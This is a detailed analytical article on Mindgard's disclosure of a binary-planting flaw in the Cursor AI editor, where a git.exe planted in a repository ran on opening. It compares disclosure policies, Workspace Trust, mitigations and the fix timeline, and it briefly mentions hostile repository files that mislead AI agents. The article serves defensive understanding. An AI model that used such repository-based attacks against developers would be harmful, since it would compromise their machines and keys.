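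Mindgard's conclusion also goes further than its premises. They support warning users, but a researcher can do that without releasing every detail. Mindgard described a choice between staying silent and disclosing the issue publicly, as if public disclosure came in only one form.

### The older debate

Supporters of coordinated disclosure point out that attackers read security reports too. Supporters of full disclosure reply that a vendor has little reason to hurry while nobody else knows about the flaw. As a compromise, many organizations now give the vendor a fixed deadline, after which the researcher publishes whether or not there is a fix.

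CERT/CC, a US government-funded center that helps researchers and vendors handle vulnerability reports, adopted a deadline of this kind in October 2000. It announced on the security mailing list Bugtraq that it would publish flaws 45 days after receiving them, even if no patch existed (CERT/CC, 2000). According to Government Technology, it continued to withhold working attack code.

The argument resumed in 2010, when the Google engineer Tavis Ormandy published attack code for a Windows XP flaw five days after reporting it to Microsoft. Microsoft was furious and argued that only active attacks could justify going public before a fix, and that even then the researcher should concentrate on workarounds. By that standard Mindgard should have kept waiting, since nobody had reported an attack.

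Aaron Portnoy took the other side of that argument in 2010, when he managed research at the Zero Day Initiative. The program had about 120 reported flaws that vendors had not fixed, some of them three years old. In CRN's *HP's Zero Day Initiative Gives Vendors Patching Deadline*, he defended a new six-month limit, after which the program would release a limited advisory with basic information to help customers reduce the risk. "For every day a vulnerability goes unpatched, end users are susceptible," he said. Sixteen years later, he gave Cursor about a month longer than that limit but then published much more than a limited advisory.

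### How long do other organizations wait?

Google Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw. If a fix arrives in time, the team waits another 30 days so that users can install it. If not, it publishes the technical report at the deadline, or up to 14 days later if the vendor has committed to a fix within that time. According to its policy page (Google Project Zero, 2019), Google's researchers had previously let vendors set the timing for more than a decade, but many fixes took over six months and some never came.

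Vendors usually meet the deadline. By July 2025 they had fixed about 95.5 percent of 2,131 flaws in time, and the team had published the other 95 without a patch. Its longest listed extension was 216 days, for Spectre and Meltdown, processor design flaws that affected much of the computer industry. Cursor had almost that long to fix a flaw with a well-known remedy.

CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still has the 45-day deadline, though CERT/CC can shorten or extend it. The Zero Day Initiative's *Disclosure Policy* gives vendors 120 days, down from the 180 that Portnoy defended. The program can also publish after 15 business days if every reasonable attempt to reach a vendor has failed. That period would have ended in early January, about a week before Cursor's security chief replied to Mindgard.

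HackerOne's rules are less clear-cut. The version in force on July 14 allowed researchers to publish as a last resort if 180 days had passed and the customer was unable or unwilling to give a disclosure timeline. Mindgard published on the 180th day, after receiving disclosure guidance from HackerOne in June, so it probably chose the date with this rule in mind.

The table shows when each deadline would have arrived. The first three rows count from Mindgard's first email to Cursor on December 15, 2025, although CERT/CC would start counting only when someone reported the flaw to it.

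| Policy | Deadline if there is no fix | What it allows the public to see | Date in this case |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | A note about the vulnerability | January 29, 2026 |
| Google Project Zero | 90 days | The full technical report | March 15, 2026 |
| Zero Day Initiative | 120 days | A limited advisory with workarounds | April 14, 2026 |
| HackerOne, rules in force on July 14 | 180 days without a disclosure timeline | The contents of the report | July 14, 2026, counting from the HackerOne submission |

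Mindgard waited 211 days before publishing, which was more than four times CERT/CC's deadline, more than twice Google's and 91 days longer than the Zero Day Initiative's. A critic could reasonably complain that it waited too long. If the flaw was dangerous enough to justify full disclosure in July, users also needed a warning in the spring.

The HackerOne date does not prove that Mindgard had permission to publish. Cursor's program was private, and under HackerOne's rules private programs were "subject to strict non-disclosure by default." HackerOne advised researchers who intended to publish to stay out of them. If a customer's own policy conflicted with HackerOne's rules, the customer's policy took priority, and Cursor's policy for the private program is not public. Mindgard first reported the flaw by email, then resubmitted it through the private program after Cursor's security chief invited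 it to. In its public statement, Cursor did not accuse Mindgard of breaking any rule.

HackerOne tightened the last-resort rule on July 27, thirteen days after the disclosure. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards* now start the 180 days at a formal request to disclose, require the researcher to follow up at least every 30 days, and let a customer's policy forbid publication altogether. If Mindgard's June 1 notice had counted as a formal request, the earliest it could have published under the new rule was November 28. HackerOne has not linked the change to Mindgard, and the timing alone is not evidence of a link.

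### The case against publishing everything

Mindgard told attackers and users about the flaw at the same time. Its post named the product, the file and the location, and attackers needed little skill to use these details. Mindgard described the flaw as "almost boring in its simplicity."

Google Project Zero argues that publishing an unfixed flaw does little to help attackers in the short term, but its reasons do not fit this case. The team usually publishes one part of a longer attack, so a criminal still has to find the other parts and combine them. Anyone with the skill to do that could probably have managed without the report. The Cursor flaw was a complete attack, except that the attacker had to get a victim to open the folder. Project Zero also notes that attackers who reuse published flaws prefer design mistakes and other flaws that need little extra work, and Cursor's was one of these.

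Users were also less likely than attackers to see the post. A company with a security team might read it the same day and block the file on every laptop, but the bakery developer has no security team and may never read security news. She would have kept opening strangers' repositories while more people knew how to attack her. Cursor could have reached her with an update or a message in the editor, but Mindgard could reach her only through its blog and the press.

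The press covered this disclosure widely, but a researcher cannot count on that. *Opening the Folder Was the Exploit* (paddo, 2026) reports that when Manifold Security published a set of related flaws in seven AI coding tools in September, a post about it on the discussion forum Hacker News got three points and one comment.

CERT/CC is willing to publish without a fix but shares some of this caution. It warns that when nobody has seen an attack, "gratuitously announcing vulnerabilities may not be in the best interest of public safety." But it was explaining why it does not use a deadline shorter than 45 days, and Mindgard had waited much longer.

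### Could attackers have found the flaw anyway?

The flaw was simple, which made it easy to discover as well as to reuse. An attacker who knew about binary planting could have tested Cursor in a few minutes. In 2020 Blaze Information Security had demonstrated the same weakness in Microsoft's Git login tool, also using a copy of Calculator renamed git.exe. The Hacker News reported that the security company Cymulate published findings on this type of flaw in several AI coding tools on June 4, 2026. Cymulate had also reported one to Cursor. Anyone who read its findings had an obvious reason to test Cursor's editor next.

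Researchers often find the same flaws independently. paddo wrote that five of the eight reports in Manifold's September research came back as duplicates, which normally means someone else had already reported the problem. Those flaws involved Git's settings rather than a planted program, and the people who reported them first were presumably researchers too. Still, the duplicates suggest that many people were examining how coding tools use Git. Project Zero's policy is based partly on a similar concern, that attackers find or buy many of the flaws that researchers report.

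This reply weakens the case for secrecy but doesn't eliminate it. Before July 14, an attacker had to think of testing Cursor and then do it. Afterward, anyone could read that the attack worked and that Mindgard knew of no fix. The number of possible attackers must have grown, even if the most capable ones learned nothing new. No attacks from before or after publication have come to light, so there is no measured harm to weigh against the benefit.

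Like Mindgard, Manifold published before every vendor had a fix. Four of the eight flaws it disclosed were still unpatched at the time, according to The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026).

### Was it "the only protection left"?

Mindgard had at least three steps available other than full disclosure. Its own timeline does not support the title's claim that full disclosure was "the only protection left," or the post's claim that Mindgard had tried "every available channel."

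Mindgard could have published a warning without the details. Google's Project Zero has done this since July 2025, when it began a trial of the practice (Willis, 2025). Within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team publishes the names of the vendor and product, the date of the report and the date the deadline expires. It was still updating its public list of these reports, *Reporting Transparency* (Google Project Zero, 2025), in November 2026. Mindgard's LinkedIn post in January was public, but the timeline describes it as a request for a contact at Cursor and doesn't mention a warning to users.

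A limited warning would have helped individual users more than company administrators. Mindgard advised individuals to open untrusted repositories only in an isolated environment, such as a disposable virtual machine, which they could do without knowing the name of the file. It advised administrators to block the file by name, so they needed that detail. A skilled attacker could also have guessed the rest from a vague warning, especially after Cymulate's post. Withholding the details might therefore have delayed attackers by only a few days, but a few days of press attention might have been enough to get an answer from Cursor.

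Mindgard could also have set a public deadline. Project Zero states its 90-day limit in its first message to the vendor, so the vendor knows what will happen if it doesn't respond. Mindgard's timeline records no deadline in December or January. In June it told HackerOne that it intended to publish, but the timeline records no planned publication date and no direct notice to Cursor's security chief, whom Mindgard had emailed in March. Mindgard could easily have sent the security chief a publication date. CERT/CC, by comparison, promises to make "a good faith effort" to tell vendors before it publishes.

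Mindgard's third option was to ask a coordinating body for help. CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* describes how, when a vendor stops responding, some reporters publish after giving notice and others ask CERT/CC to help reach the vendor. HackerOne did some of this work by contacting Cursor on Mindgard's behalf, but Cursor was HackerOne's customer. The timeline lists no contact with CERT/CC.

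CERT/CC accepts only some cases, and it might have done no better with Cursor than Mindgard did. If it had accepted this case on February 16, when Mindgard's first request for an update went unanswered, its usual disclosure deadline would have fallen on April 2, more than three months before Mindgard published. CERT/CC also posts vendors' statements with its notes, so readers might have seen Cursor's "out of scope" argument next to the description of the flaw.

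Mindgard was therefore wrong to say "only." It had a much stronger case that private reporting had failed and that users needed to hear from someone other than Cursor. Any of the three steps might have failed too, but Mindgard could still have published everything a few weeks later.

A firm about to publish an attack on an unpatched product should first test the current version, which would have been easy for Mindgard to do. It had last confirmed the flaw on April 30, in a version that was well out of date by July. If Cursor did fix the flaw on July 13, a test on the morning of publication might have shown it, and Mindgard could have told users to update instead of telling them there was no fix.

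### What did publication change?

Cursor responded publicly within a day of the disclosure, VulnCheck published a CVE record within three days, and Cursor confirmed a fix in August.

Publication almost certainly caused Cursor's public response, since Cursor had ignored months of private requests and titled its statement "Addressing the recent Mindgard report." Publication almost certainly led to the CVE record too, since VulnCheck cites Mindgard's post as its technical source. Both results fit the view of Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, who argued in *Adventures in Disclosure* (2023) that "disclosure drives action." Neither result by itself made anyone's laptop safer, though a CVE number helps companies track a flaw.

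At least one company acted on the information. Its security team paused its use of Cursor, according to a customer's post in the forum thread *Request for official public advisory or changelog entry for the git.exe (CWE-426)*. This supports Mindgard's claim that organizations could make their own decisions once they knew. But one company with its own security staff is little evidence about people who work alone.

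The cause of the fix is much less certain, and Cursor has not explained why it changed the software. If the fix went out on July 13, as a Cursor spokesperson reportedly said, the July 14 disclosure came too late to cause it. The prospect of disclosure could still have prompted it. HackerOne had known of Mindgard's plan for six weeks and may have told Cursor, or a journalist may have asked Cursor for comment before the post appeared. Cymulate's work in June or routine engineering could also have led to the fix. If the fix actually went out later, public pressure becomes a likelier explanation.

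The forum customer tested a recent version of Cursor and reported that the planted file no longer seemed to run, even with Workspace Trust turned off. The customer was still asking Cursor whether it had changed the code, so the fix had apparently reached users before Cursor explained it to them. The test does not show whether the change came before or after July 14.

Cursor's handling of other reports doesn't settle the question either. Cursor fixed the flaw Novee reported in February without a public dispute, so it did not always need one to act. It also fixed the flaw in its command-line agent within three days of Manifold's private report, and Manifold did not publish until August 10, according to Infosecurity Magazine. But Manifold reported that flaw six days after Mindgard's disclosure, when Cursor was already facing criticism for ignoring researchers. Private reporting may have worked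 on its own, or Mindgard's publicity may have made Cursor pay more attention to reports.

Early press criticism focused mainly on Cursor. Sourav Rudra of It's FOSS wrote that Cursor's first comment to Dark Reading "isn't very confidence-instilling" for a problem of this size. The Hacker News questioned Mindgard about its old test results but did not say whether Mindgard should have published before a fix. Neither outlet quoted an independent security researcher on that decision.

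## Was it Cursor's job to prevent this, or the user's?

Preventing this flaw was Cursor's job. Only Cursor could change where its editor looked for Git, and by default the editor never asked users whether they trusted a folder. Cursor had a better case for refusing to pay for the report, but its public statement conflated that question with who was responsible for preventing the flaw.

### Cursor's July 15 statement

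Cursor replied to Mindgard on its own forum the day after the disclosure. It said it had reviewed the report and found it out of scope for its bug bounty program. Its reason was that it operates under a "shared responsibility model" for whatever customers bring into the editor, including repositories, prompts, rules, tools and MCP servers, which are programs that connect an AI model to other software and data. Cursor said that customers choose these things and that it gives them controls to help decide what to trust. Reports that depend on something malicious already being there "generally fall outside the scope" of the program.

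Cursor admitted that it failed to "close the loop" with the researcher, and in its post it promised only better communication. As The Hacker News noted, Cursor did not name a fixed version or say that the editor's behavior would change. Instead, it offered Workspace Trust, an optional setting that opens unapproved folders in a restricted mode.

Cursor's argument is reasonable for much of its list, especially where the danger is prompt injection. In the September 2026 version of its *Agent Security* page, Cursor warns customers that the settings that let agents run commands without asking are "best-effort guardrails rather than a hard security boundary." If Cursor paid for every report of a hostile document misleading a model, it could pay many times for one problem that it can't fully solve. But the Git flaw involved no model and had a well-known remedy.

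In its forum post, Cursor ruled only on the bounty, but some readers took the statement to mean more. The Stack's *Cursor says seven-month unresolved bug is not its responsibility* described the company as denying responsibility for the bug, and Mindgard wrote that Cursor had placed the flaw outside "its definition of a security issue." Cursor did give customers a setting to turn on without promising a fix, so they could reasonably conclude that it was leaving the problem to them.

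### Where shared responsibility comes from

The idea comes from cloud computing, where customers rent computers that another company runs. The bakery's website might sit on a rented server. The cloud company guards the building, maintains the machines and keeps its customers' data separate. The developer chooses who can log in and whether the file of cake orders is public. She is at fault if she makes that file public by mistake, while the cloud company is at fault if a flaw in its systems lets another customer read it.

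Dividing responsibility works when each side knows what it is responsible for and can control it. Mindgard accepted the model on those terms and argued that it succeeds because customers get "meaningful opportunities to make informed decisions about trust."

Responsibility is harder to assign for a desktop editor than for a rented server, because Cursor runs on the customer's own laptop, among files she put there, and she controls more of the surroundings than a cloud customer does. She still doesn't control the editor's code. She could choose whether to open the calendar's folder, but not where Cursor searched for Git, and she had no way of knowing that the search included that folder.

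*Security and Privacy Hardening*, Cursor's guide for companies that use the editor, supports this division of responsibility. It says Cursor "builds, secures, and operates the platform" while customers decide how to configure and adopt it. The way the editor finds a helper program is, by any ordinary reading, part of the platform. Cursor's public guidance described no setting that let customers choose a safer search.

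Customers may also have had trouble finding that guide. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' policies, first detected a link to the guide on Cursor's security page on July 16, the day after the forum statement. The previous version it recorded, from June 10, had no link. The guide may be older than the link, and Cursor has not connected the change to Mindgard's report.

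### Mindgard's reply

Mindgard answered in its follow-up post that developers open unfamiliar repositories to inspect them, and that when they did, Cursor executed code without asking them. "Shared responsibility depends upon software exposing the decisions users are expected to make," Mindgard wrote.

This is its best argument, because the flaw is a failure even under Cursor's own model. Cursor's statement relies on customers having decided to allow a repository. But according to Cursor's *Identity and Access Management* page, the editor automatically trusts every workspace when Workspace Trust is off. With the default settings, Cursor therefore treated a user's decision to open a folder as a decision to trust it.

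Mindgard overstated the history when it claimed that for decades developers have consistently expected that opening a repository would not run anything in it. They may have expected that, but editors did not always work that way. Microsoft added Workspace Trust to VS Code in 2021 because many of the editor's features could run tools automatically, which a malicious project could exploit. The *Workspace Trust* documentation still warns about this. The history supports Cursor's side a little, since careful developers had reason to know that an editor does more than display text. But it supports Mindgard's side more, because Microsoft changed its software instead of leaving users to work out the danger.

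Mindgard also distinguished paying for the report from fixing the flaw. It accepted that vendors may decide which reports they pay for, and that reasonable people can disagree about the limits. But in its view, bounty rules can't settle whether customers can expect a company to fix dangerous behavior, which is an engineering question. Mindgard asked for a public commitment to fix the flaw, a timeline, and a demonstration that the protection Cursor recommended worked.

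Cursor had already promised something close to the first of these. On its security page, it invites anyone who believes they have found a vulnerability to report it, and promises to address reports "as soon as we are able." The promise doesn't exclude reports outside the bounty's scope.

Cursor had previously treated some attacks from malicious repositories as its own problem to fix. In 2025, a file supplied by a repository could start an attacker's server when someone opened the project. Cursor patched that flaw, which received a CVE number and a severity score of 8.8, according to Infosecurity Magazine's article on Manifold Security's findings. Manifold counted two earlier cases in which Cursor had published advisories for flaws of this pattern. The word "generally" in the July statement allows exceptions, but Cursor did not explain why it made them for those flaws and not for the one Mindgard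 reported.

### What does Workspace Trust do?

Workspace Trust came to Cursor from VS Code. It lets a user look through a folder in Restricted Mode before deciding whether to trust it. She can still read and edit the files, but VS Code switches off or limits six kinds of features that could run something from the folder:

- AI agents, because a file could contain instructions that mislead them
- the terminal, where some set-ups run scripts from the current folder
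- tasks, which are commands stored with the project
- debugging, which starts other programs
- some of the project's own settings, since these can name a program to run
- extensions whose makers have not declared them safe for untrusted folders

In VS Code the feature is on by default. A new folder opens in Restricted Mode with a banner across the top, and the user can choose to trust it later. The bakery developer could read the calendar's code in this mode and lose little except the AI.

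Cursor ships with the feature off, and this was still the default in the September 2026 version of its documentation. Users who turn it on can choose between normal and restricted mode when they open a new workspace. But Cursor advises against relying on restricted mode for strangers' code, because it "breaks AI features," and recommends "a basic text editor instead."

That advice was the closest thing to a warning that Cursor's customers had, and it counts somewhat in the company's favor, since anyone who followed it would have been safe from this flaw. But the only reason the page gives for using another program is the loss of AI features, and its section on Workspace Trust doesn't mention that opening a folder in normal mode might run code from it. The page also says that terminal commands need the user's approval by default. A developer who read both passages could easily conclude that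 Cursor would ask before running anything.

Companies can turn the feature on for all their staff through device management, the software IT departments use to control work computers. Cursor says such a policy overrides the employee's own setting. The editor then has to ask whether to trust a folder, but the employee still answers, and Cursor remembers the answer for each folder. An employee who clicks "trust" out of habit gets little protection. Cursor presents these policies as part of its Enterprise offering, so a freelancer would have to learn about the setting and turn it on herself.

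### The same answer since 2023

People had been objecting to Cursor's default for more than two years before Mindgard's disclosure. According to Imperva's *Cursor’s Magic Comes with a Catch*, someone described on GitHub in November 2023 how a project could use its settings to run code in Cursor without the user's approval. A maintainer replied that Workspace Trust was off by default and that users could enable it.

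Oasis Security drew wider attention to the complaint in September 2025. It showed that a project could include a task set to run when someone opened the folder, and that Cursor would run the task without asking, whereas VS Code would have blocked it until the user trusted the folder. According to Oasis Security's *Open Repo, Get Pwned (Cursor RCE)* (2025), Cursor told the company that users could turn on Workspace Trust and that it would soon publish new security guidance. Help Net Security's *Default Cursor setting can be exploited to run malicious code* (2025) reported that Cursor also told the researchers that Workspace Trust disables AI and other features, and found no sign that Cursor planned to change the default.

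In an earlier version of its *Agent Security* page, online by October 2025, Cursor warned that restricted mode breaks "AI and other features our users typically use Cursor for." Mindgard later objected that Cursor was asking people to give up the product's main function to stay safe, and that the danger returned as soon as they trusted a folder.

The objection is strong for anyone who wants the AI's help with unfamiliar code. The bakery developer might open the calendar in Cursor to ask the AI what the code does, and restricted mode would stop her from asking when she most needed its help.

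The criticism is weaker when applied to Restricted Mode. VS Code also disables agents in untrusted folders, and any editor with agents faces the same conflict. Microsoft turned the protection on by default despite the inconvenience, while Cursor left users to turn it on themselves. Cursor had more to lose, because a new customer who opened a project and found the AI switched off might think the product was broken.

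A vendor can also restrict less. Zed, a competing code editor, introduced a restricted mode for newly opened projects in December 2025 after receiving vulnerability reports. Until the user approves a project, Zed won't apply the project's own settings, start MCP servers, or launch the code-analysis programs specified in those settings. This lets the user review the project first.

Cursor's default was therefore a deliberate choice with a known risk, and the company had defended it before. The Git lookup was probably an oversight, but the default made that oversight harder to excuse because it turned off the one general protection Cursor could have cited in its defense.

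### Would Workspace Trust have stopped this flaw?

Nobody has published a test that answers this question. In its July statement, Cursor described restricted mode as preventing malicious repositories "from automatically executing code." Microsoft is more cautious about the original feature in VS Code, saying that Restricted Mode "tries to prevent" automatic execution and warning that a malicious extension can ignore it.

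The Git lookup is not one of the six kinds of features that VS Code lists. Mindgard argued that the lookup happened while Cursor was loading the project, outside the mechanisms that Workspace Trust was designed to govern. That is plausible but unproven, because Mindgard's log does not show which part of Cursor made the request. If the request came from an extension that restricted mode disables, the setting would probably have worked. According to The Hacker News, the setting could help only if Cursor checked for trust before it looked for Git.

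The Oasis case was simpler because the attack used a task, and Restricted Mode is partly meant to block tasks. Cursor gave Mindgard essentially the same answer it had given Oasis, without showing that the answer applied to a different kind of attack.

Mindgard could have tested whether restricted mode stopped the flaw by turning on Workspace Trust, opening its test repository in restricted mode and checking whether Calculator opened. This would have taken a few minutes. Its first post doesn't mention Workspace Trust. In the follow-up, Mindgard complained that Cursor had "not publicly demonstrated" that restricted mode stopped the flaw, but it did not report testing this itself.

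The result would have mattered to both Mindgard and Cursor. Cursor closed Manifold's report later in July partly because Manifold had not shown a way around Workspace Trust, according to Infosecurity Magazine. If Calculator had opened in restricted mode, Mindgard could have shown that Cursor's own control failed, badly weakening the case for ruling the report out of scope. If it had stayed closed, Cursor could have offered worried customers a proven protection.

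Workspace Trust might not have stopped Cursor from looking for Git in an untrusted folder. Cyber Security News' *Critical Cursor 0-day Vulnerability Enables Arbitrary Code Execution Attacks* (2026) describes a later test of Trae, another AI code editor, which has Workspace Trust on by default. Trae still looked for Git repeatedly inside a folder that the user had not trusted. The account is secondhand and reports only that Trae searched there, not that it ran a planted program. Cursor might also have behaved differently.

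The flaw that Manifold found in Cursor's command-line agent, a different product, is a closer comparison. Cursor's programmers had mistakenly put the step that ran a repository's commands before the trust prompt, and Cursor fixed the flaw by moving that step after the prompt.

The forum customer tested a recent version of the editor, so the result can't show whether Workspace Trust would have protected anyone before the fix. Someone would need to repeat the test on an older version.

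### What does the code change imply?

In August, Cursor announced a new way for its editor to find Git. Staff told the forum customer that this change came "in addition to Workspace Trust," which they still called the broader control for untrusted repositories.

For this flaw, the change removes most of the support for Cursor's first position. Cursor could protect everyone who updated, without switching off the AI, asking users to judge a stranger's honesty or teaching them about file names. Users could have protected themselves only if they knew about the danger and gave up either the AI features or the convenience of opening a folder directly. It makes little sense to leave a risk to millions of people when one party can remove it once for everybody with little effort.

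Cursor did not fully reverse its position in August. It has not said that its January or July judgment was wrong, and its forum post still includes the original paragraph calling the report out of scope, above the August update. Companies often strengthen a product against problems for which they don't pay bounties. VulnCheck's decision to record the flaw as a vulnerability in Cursor doesn't settle whether the report qualified for a bounty either, because a CVE number doesn't determine what a private program pays for.

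A company that expects customers to manage part of a risk has to tell them the risk exists. Cursor had held the details since January but gave its customers no public warning, and sharing responsibility would not excuse that failure. The customer explained in the forum thread that the security team needed to know whether Cursor had changed the code or was relying on Workspace Trust, because the answer would change what they told their own company to enforce. Without that warning, they could not have asked this before July 14.

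Customers are still responsible for part of their own security. If the bakery developer reads the calendar's code, decides she likes it and runs it, Cursor can't reasonably be held responsible for what the code does. The same is true if she approves a folder after a clear warning, or connects an agent to a tool she knows nothing about. Cursor's model fits those decisions well because she makes them knowingly.

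Cursor fixed the flaw Manifold reported even though it closed the report as informative. This suggests that it now decides whether to fix a flaw separately from whether to pay a bounty for it, much as Mindgard wanted. Manifold objected that Cursor didn't publish an advisory. Vendors use advisories to reach people still running an affected version, who can't do their part by updating if nobody tells them they need to.

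## How could users protect themselves, and when was the flaw fixed?

Cursor tells its users to run version 3.13.25 or later. It has not said which release first contained the fix, so users should treat any older version as unsafe. Cursor did not name a safe version until August, so before then worried customers had to rely on workarounds or stop using the editor.

### What did Cursor change?

In the August update to its statement, Cursor describes three changes. The editor now locates Git itself instead of leaving the search to Windows. It starts Git using its full location on disk, which Cursor calls "a validated absolute path." It also rejects any copy of Git in the working directory or the folders above it.

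With a full path, Windows doesn't search for Git, so it can't pick up a copy from a stranger's folder. The planted git.exe is still in the calendar's folder, but Cursor runs the copy of Git that the bakery developer installed herself.

The third change is a safeguard in case the editor's own search finds a planted copy of Git. It covers the folders above the working directory because a developer may open only one part of a repository, and the stranger supplied the rest of it too. A small drawback is that Cursor will presumably ignore a copy of Git that a team deliberately keeps inside a project.

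Cursor does not explain what "validated" means. Checking that the file lies outside the project would stop Mindgard's demonstration. It would not stop an intruder who had already replaced the real Git, but an intruder with that much access would not need this flaw.

Cursor limits its description to "IDE operations," meaning those of an integrated development environment, or full-featured code editor. It does not say whether the same rules apply to commands that its AI agent runs in a terminal, to third-party extensions, or to its separate command-line agent. Cursor may have been describing only the part of the product covered by Mindgard's report, so the wording isn't evidence that any of these is vulnerable. But customers can't assume from it that the rules cover every program Cursor starts.

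Updating also does not protect keys that a planted program has already copied. Cursor's statement contains no advice on checking old project folders for a planted file or on replacing keys.

### What could users do before the fix?

Mindgard gave companies and individuals separate advice in its disclosure. It suggested that companies block any file called git.exe from running inside the folders where developers keep their projects. Administrators could do this with AppLocker or Windows App Control, Microsoft tools that let them decide which programs may run on their staff's computers.

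The rule needs to specify both the program's name and its location. Blocking the name everywhere would disable the real Git, and blocking every program in project folders would stop programmers from running the software they build there. Few people have a good reason to keep Git itself inside a project, so a rule that combines the two stops the attack with little disruption.

Mindgard advised against blocking malicious files by hash in this case, though security teams often do so. A hash is a fingerprint calculated from a file's contents, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different one. An attacker could therefore use a slightly altered program in every repository, and a blocklist would catch only the copies that someone had already found and reported. A rule based on a file's location works regardless of the file's contents.

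This rule protects only the folders on the administrator's list. A repository that a developer clones to her desktop or a second drive may not be covered, so the administrator has to find out where everyone keeps their code. A more precise rule would stop Cursor from starting the planted file wherever the project was, but Mindgard pointed out that Windows has no general built-in rule that blocks a program only when a particular other program starts it. That usually requires endpoint detection and response software, which monitors activity on a company's computers. A small business may not have it.

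Mindgard told individuals to open untrusted repositories only in a virtual machine, Windows Sandbox or another disposable environment. A virtual machine is a simulated computer that runs in a window on the real one. Windows Sandbox is Microsoft's ready-made version, and closing it deletes everything inside. A planted program running in such an environment could normally reach only what the user had brought in.

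This protects well but is inconvenient for everyday work. The bakery developer would have to install Cursor in the sandbox each time and save anything she wanted to keep before closing it. If she copied her SSH keys into the sandbox for convenience, the planted program could steal them. If she decided the calendar looked safe and moved its folder to her normal desktop, opening it there in an unpatched version of Cursor would put her at risk again. Windows Home doesn't include Windows Sandbox, so some freelancers would have had to set up a virtual machine themselves.

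Cursor itself recommended Workspace Trust, but nobody had publicly tested it against this flaw. Neither company suggested the simplest precaution, looking through a folder's file list before opening it in the editor. Users would have to remember to do this every time, including after downloading changes to a project that was previously clean.

### When did the fix reach users?

Cursor has given two accounts of the timing that are hard to reconcile. It told Dark Reading, in a comment quoted by It's FOSS, that it was "addressing this." Later press coverage quoted it as saying that the issue was "addressed on July 13, 2026."

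The second quotation is difficult to trace. A customer repeated it on Cursor's forum and attributed it only to "press outlets." *Cursor's git.exe Auto-Execute Flaw Sat Unpatched 213 Days During SpaceX Acquisition* (Callahan, 2026) credits the date to the news site Tech Times. Neither the customer nor Callahan names the spokesperson or a fixed version. Callahan's article is also weak evidence on dates, since July 13 was 210 days after Mindgard's report, not 213. Ofonagoro's account of a quiet patch may rest on the same comment from Cursor.

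Release records help narrow down when the flaw was fixed. Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor IDE* (2026) tracks new versions of the editor on two release channels, "latest" and "stable." New builds can appear on "latest" before they reach "stable."

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July 13 | Cursor "addressed" the flaw, according to the later press reports |
| July 14 or 15 | A spokesperson tells Dark Reading that Cursor is "addressing this" |
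| July 15 | The latest build is 3.11.25 and the stable one is 3.11.19; Cursor's public statement mentions no fix |
| July 27 | Both channels are on 3.13.21 |
| July 28 | Ofonagoro reports that Cursor patched the flaw before the disclosure |
| July 31 | The stable channel moves from 3.13.25 to 3.14.7 |
| August | Cursor announces the fix and tells users to run 3.13.25 or later |

According to Tech Dev Notes, Cursor's latest build was still 3.13.21 on the evening of July 27, so version 3.13.25 can't be what Cursor released on July 13. Version 3.13.25 was less than a day old, if it was out at all, when Ofonagoro's article appeared the next day. By the time Cursor recommended it in August, Tech Dev Notes had already recorded a newer stable version. The July 27 and July 31 entries list only version numbers, with no mention of Git.

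Cursor could still have released a fix on July 13 in one of the 3.11 builds. It might then have improved the fix over the next two weeks, or chosen 3.13.25 as a convenient minimum without meaning that every earlier version was vulnerable. But the spokesperson's comment to Dark Reading would be an odd way to describe a fix that customers already had. Cursor also didn't mention a released fix in its July 15 statement, where it would have been the best news.

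Another possibility is that Cursor's programmers changed the code on July 13 but the company released the change later. That would reconcile the two quotations, since a spokesperson could truthfully say on July 14 that the work was still under way. But at the rate Cursor was releasing versions, a change made on July 13 should have reached customers well before 3.13.25. "Addressed" is also vaguer than "fixed." In the July 15 statement, Cursor used "addressing" for its plan to communicate better with researchers, which involved no change to the software.

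If customers had the fix on July 13, those who installed updates promptly were already safe when Mindgard published, but if 3.13.25 was the first fixed version, every Cursor user on Windows was exposed to a publicly documented flaw for about two weeks. Neither Cursor nor an outside researcher has published which release first contained the fix, though Cursor could name it and a researcher could probably identify it by testing a few July builds.

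### The customer who asked for an official notice

A representative of the company whose security team had paused its use of Cursor wrote in the thread *Request for official public advisory or changelog entry for the git.exe (CWE-426)* that the company would "rather keep using Cursor than switch tools." The representative asked for a notice the company could link to, such as an advisory or a release-notes entry naming the fixed version, and asked where Cursor would announce future fixes.

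A Cursor employee replied with a link to the July 15 statement, which did not mention a code change. The customer asked again, citing its own test, in which the planted file no longer ran. The customer did not give the build number, so the test is evidence of a fix but not of the July 13 date.

In late August, about six weeks after the disclosure, Cursor staff confirmed the code change in the same thread and said they had updated the July statement. They promised to work on their "strategy for communicating" such issues but did not name a permanent place for security notices.

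### Why does a missing advisory matter?

Cursor does not appear to have published a formal advisory for this flaw. It updated its July forum post with the two facts customers need most, what changed and which version to install, but someone who had already read the post had little reason to look again. The post also omits CVE-2026-63093, the identifier a security team would probably search for first.

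Large companies rarely check each vendor's forum by hand. They rely on automated scanners, and the people who maintain the databases behind those scanners depend heavily on what vendors publish. When a vendor doesn't give a clear range of affected versions, others have to work it out.

*CVE-2026-63093 – Cursor*, a page from Action1, which sells software for installing updates, wrongly states that version 3.2.16 "addresses" the flaw. Mindgard demonstrated the flaw in that version. The page also recommends "Immediate Deployment," so an administrator who trusted it could have rushed to install a vulnerable version and believed the flaw was fixed.

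VulnCheck updated the CVE record on July 28, before Cursor had publicly named a fixed version, and didn't add one. The record lists only 3.2.16, but VulnCheck had set the default status to "affected," which in this format applies to every unlisted version. Read strictly, the record therefore covers 3.13.25 and everything after it. A separate field for automated matching contains only 3.2.16. Depending on which field it uses, a scanner could flag a laptop that has the fix or miss one that doesn't. The record's only link to Cursor goes to the company's home page.

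Records of other Cursor flaws make it much clearer whether the problem has been fixed. The US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-61613 Detail* gives March 31, 2026, as the date Cursor fixed a flaw in its cloud agents by requiring authentication for a part of the system that had been open. VPNCentral's *Cursor AI coding agent flaw lets malicious repositories run code on developer* names the fixed version for the flaw that Novee found.

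Cursor communicated faster during a more serious incident in the fall. On October 29, it discovered a malicious copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in its marketplace for editor add-ons. In its *Security notice*, published the same day, it estimated that at most 5,000 users were affected and explained how to check and clean a computer. Two weeks later, in *An update on our recent security incident*, it explained how the attack had begun and said it had contacted every affected customer directly.

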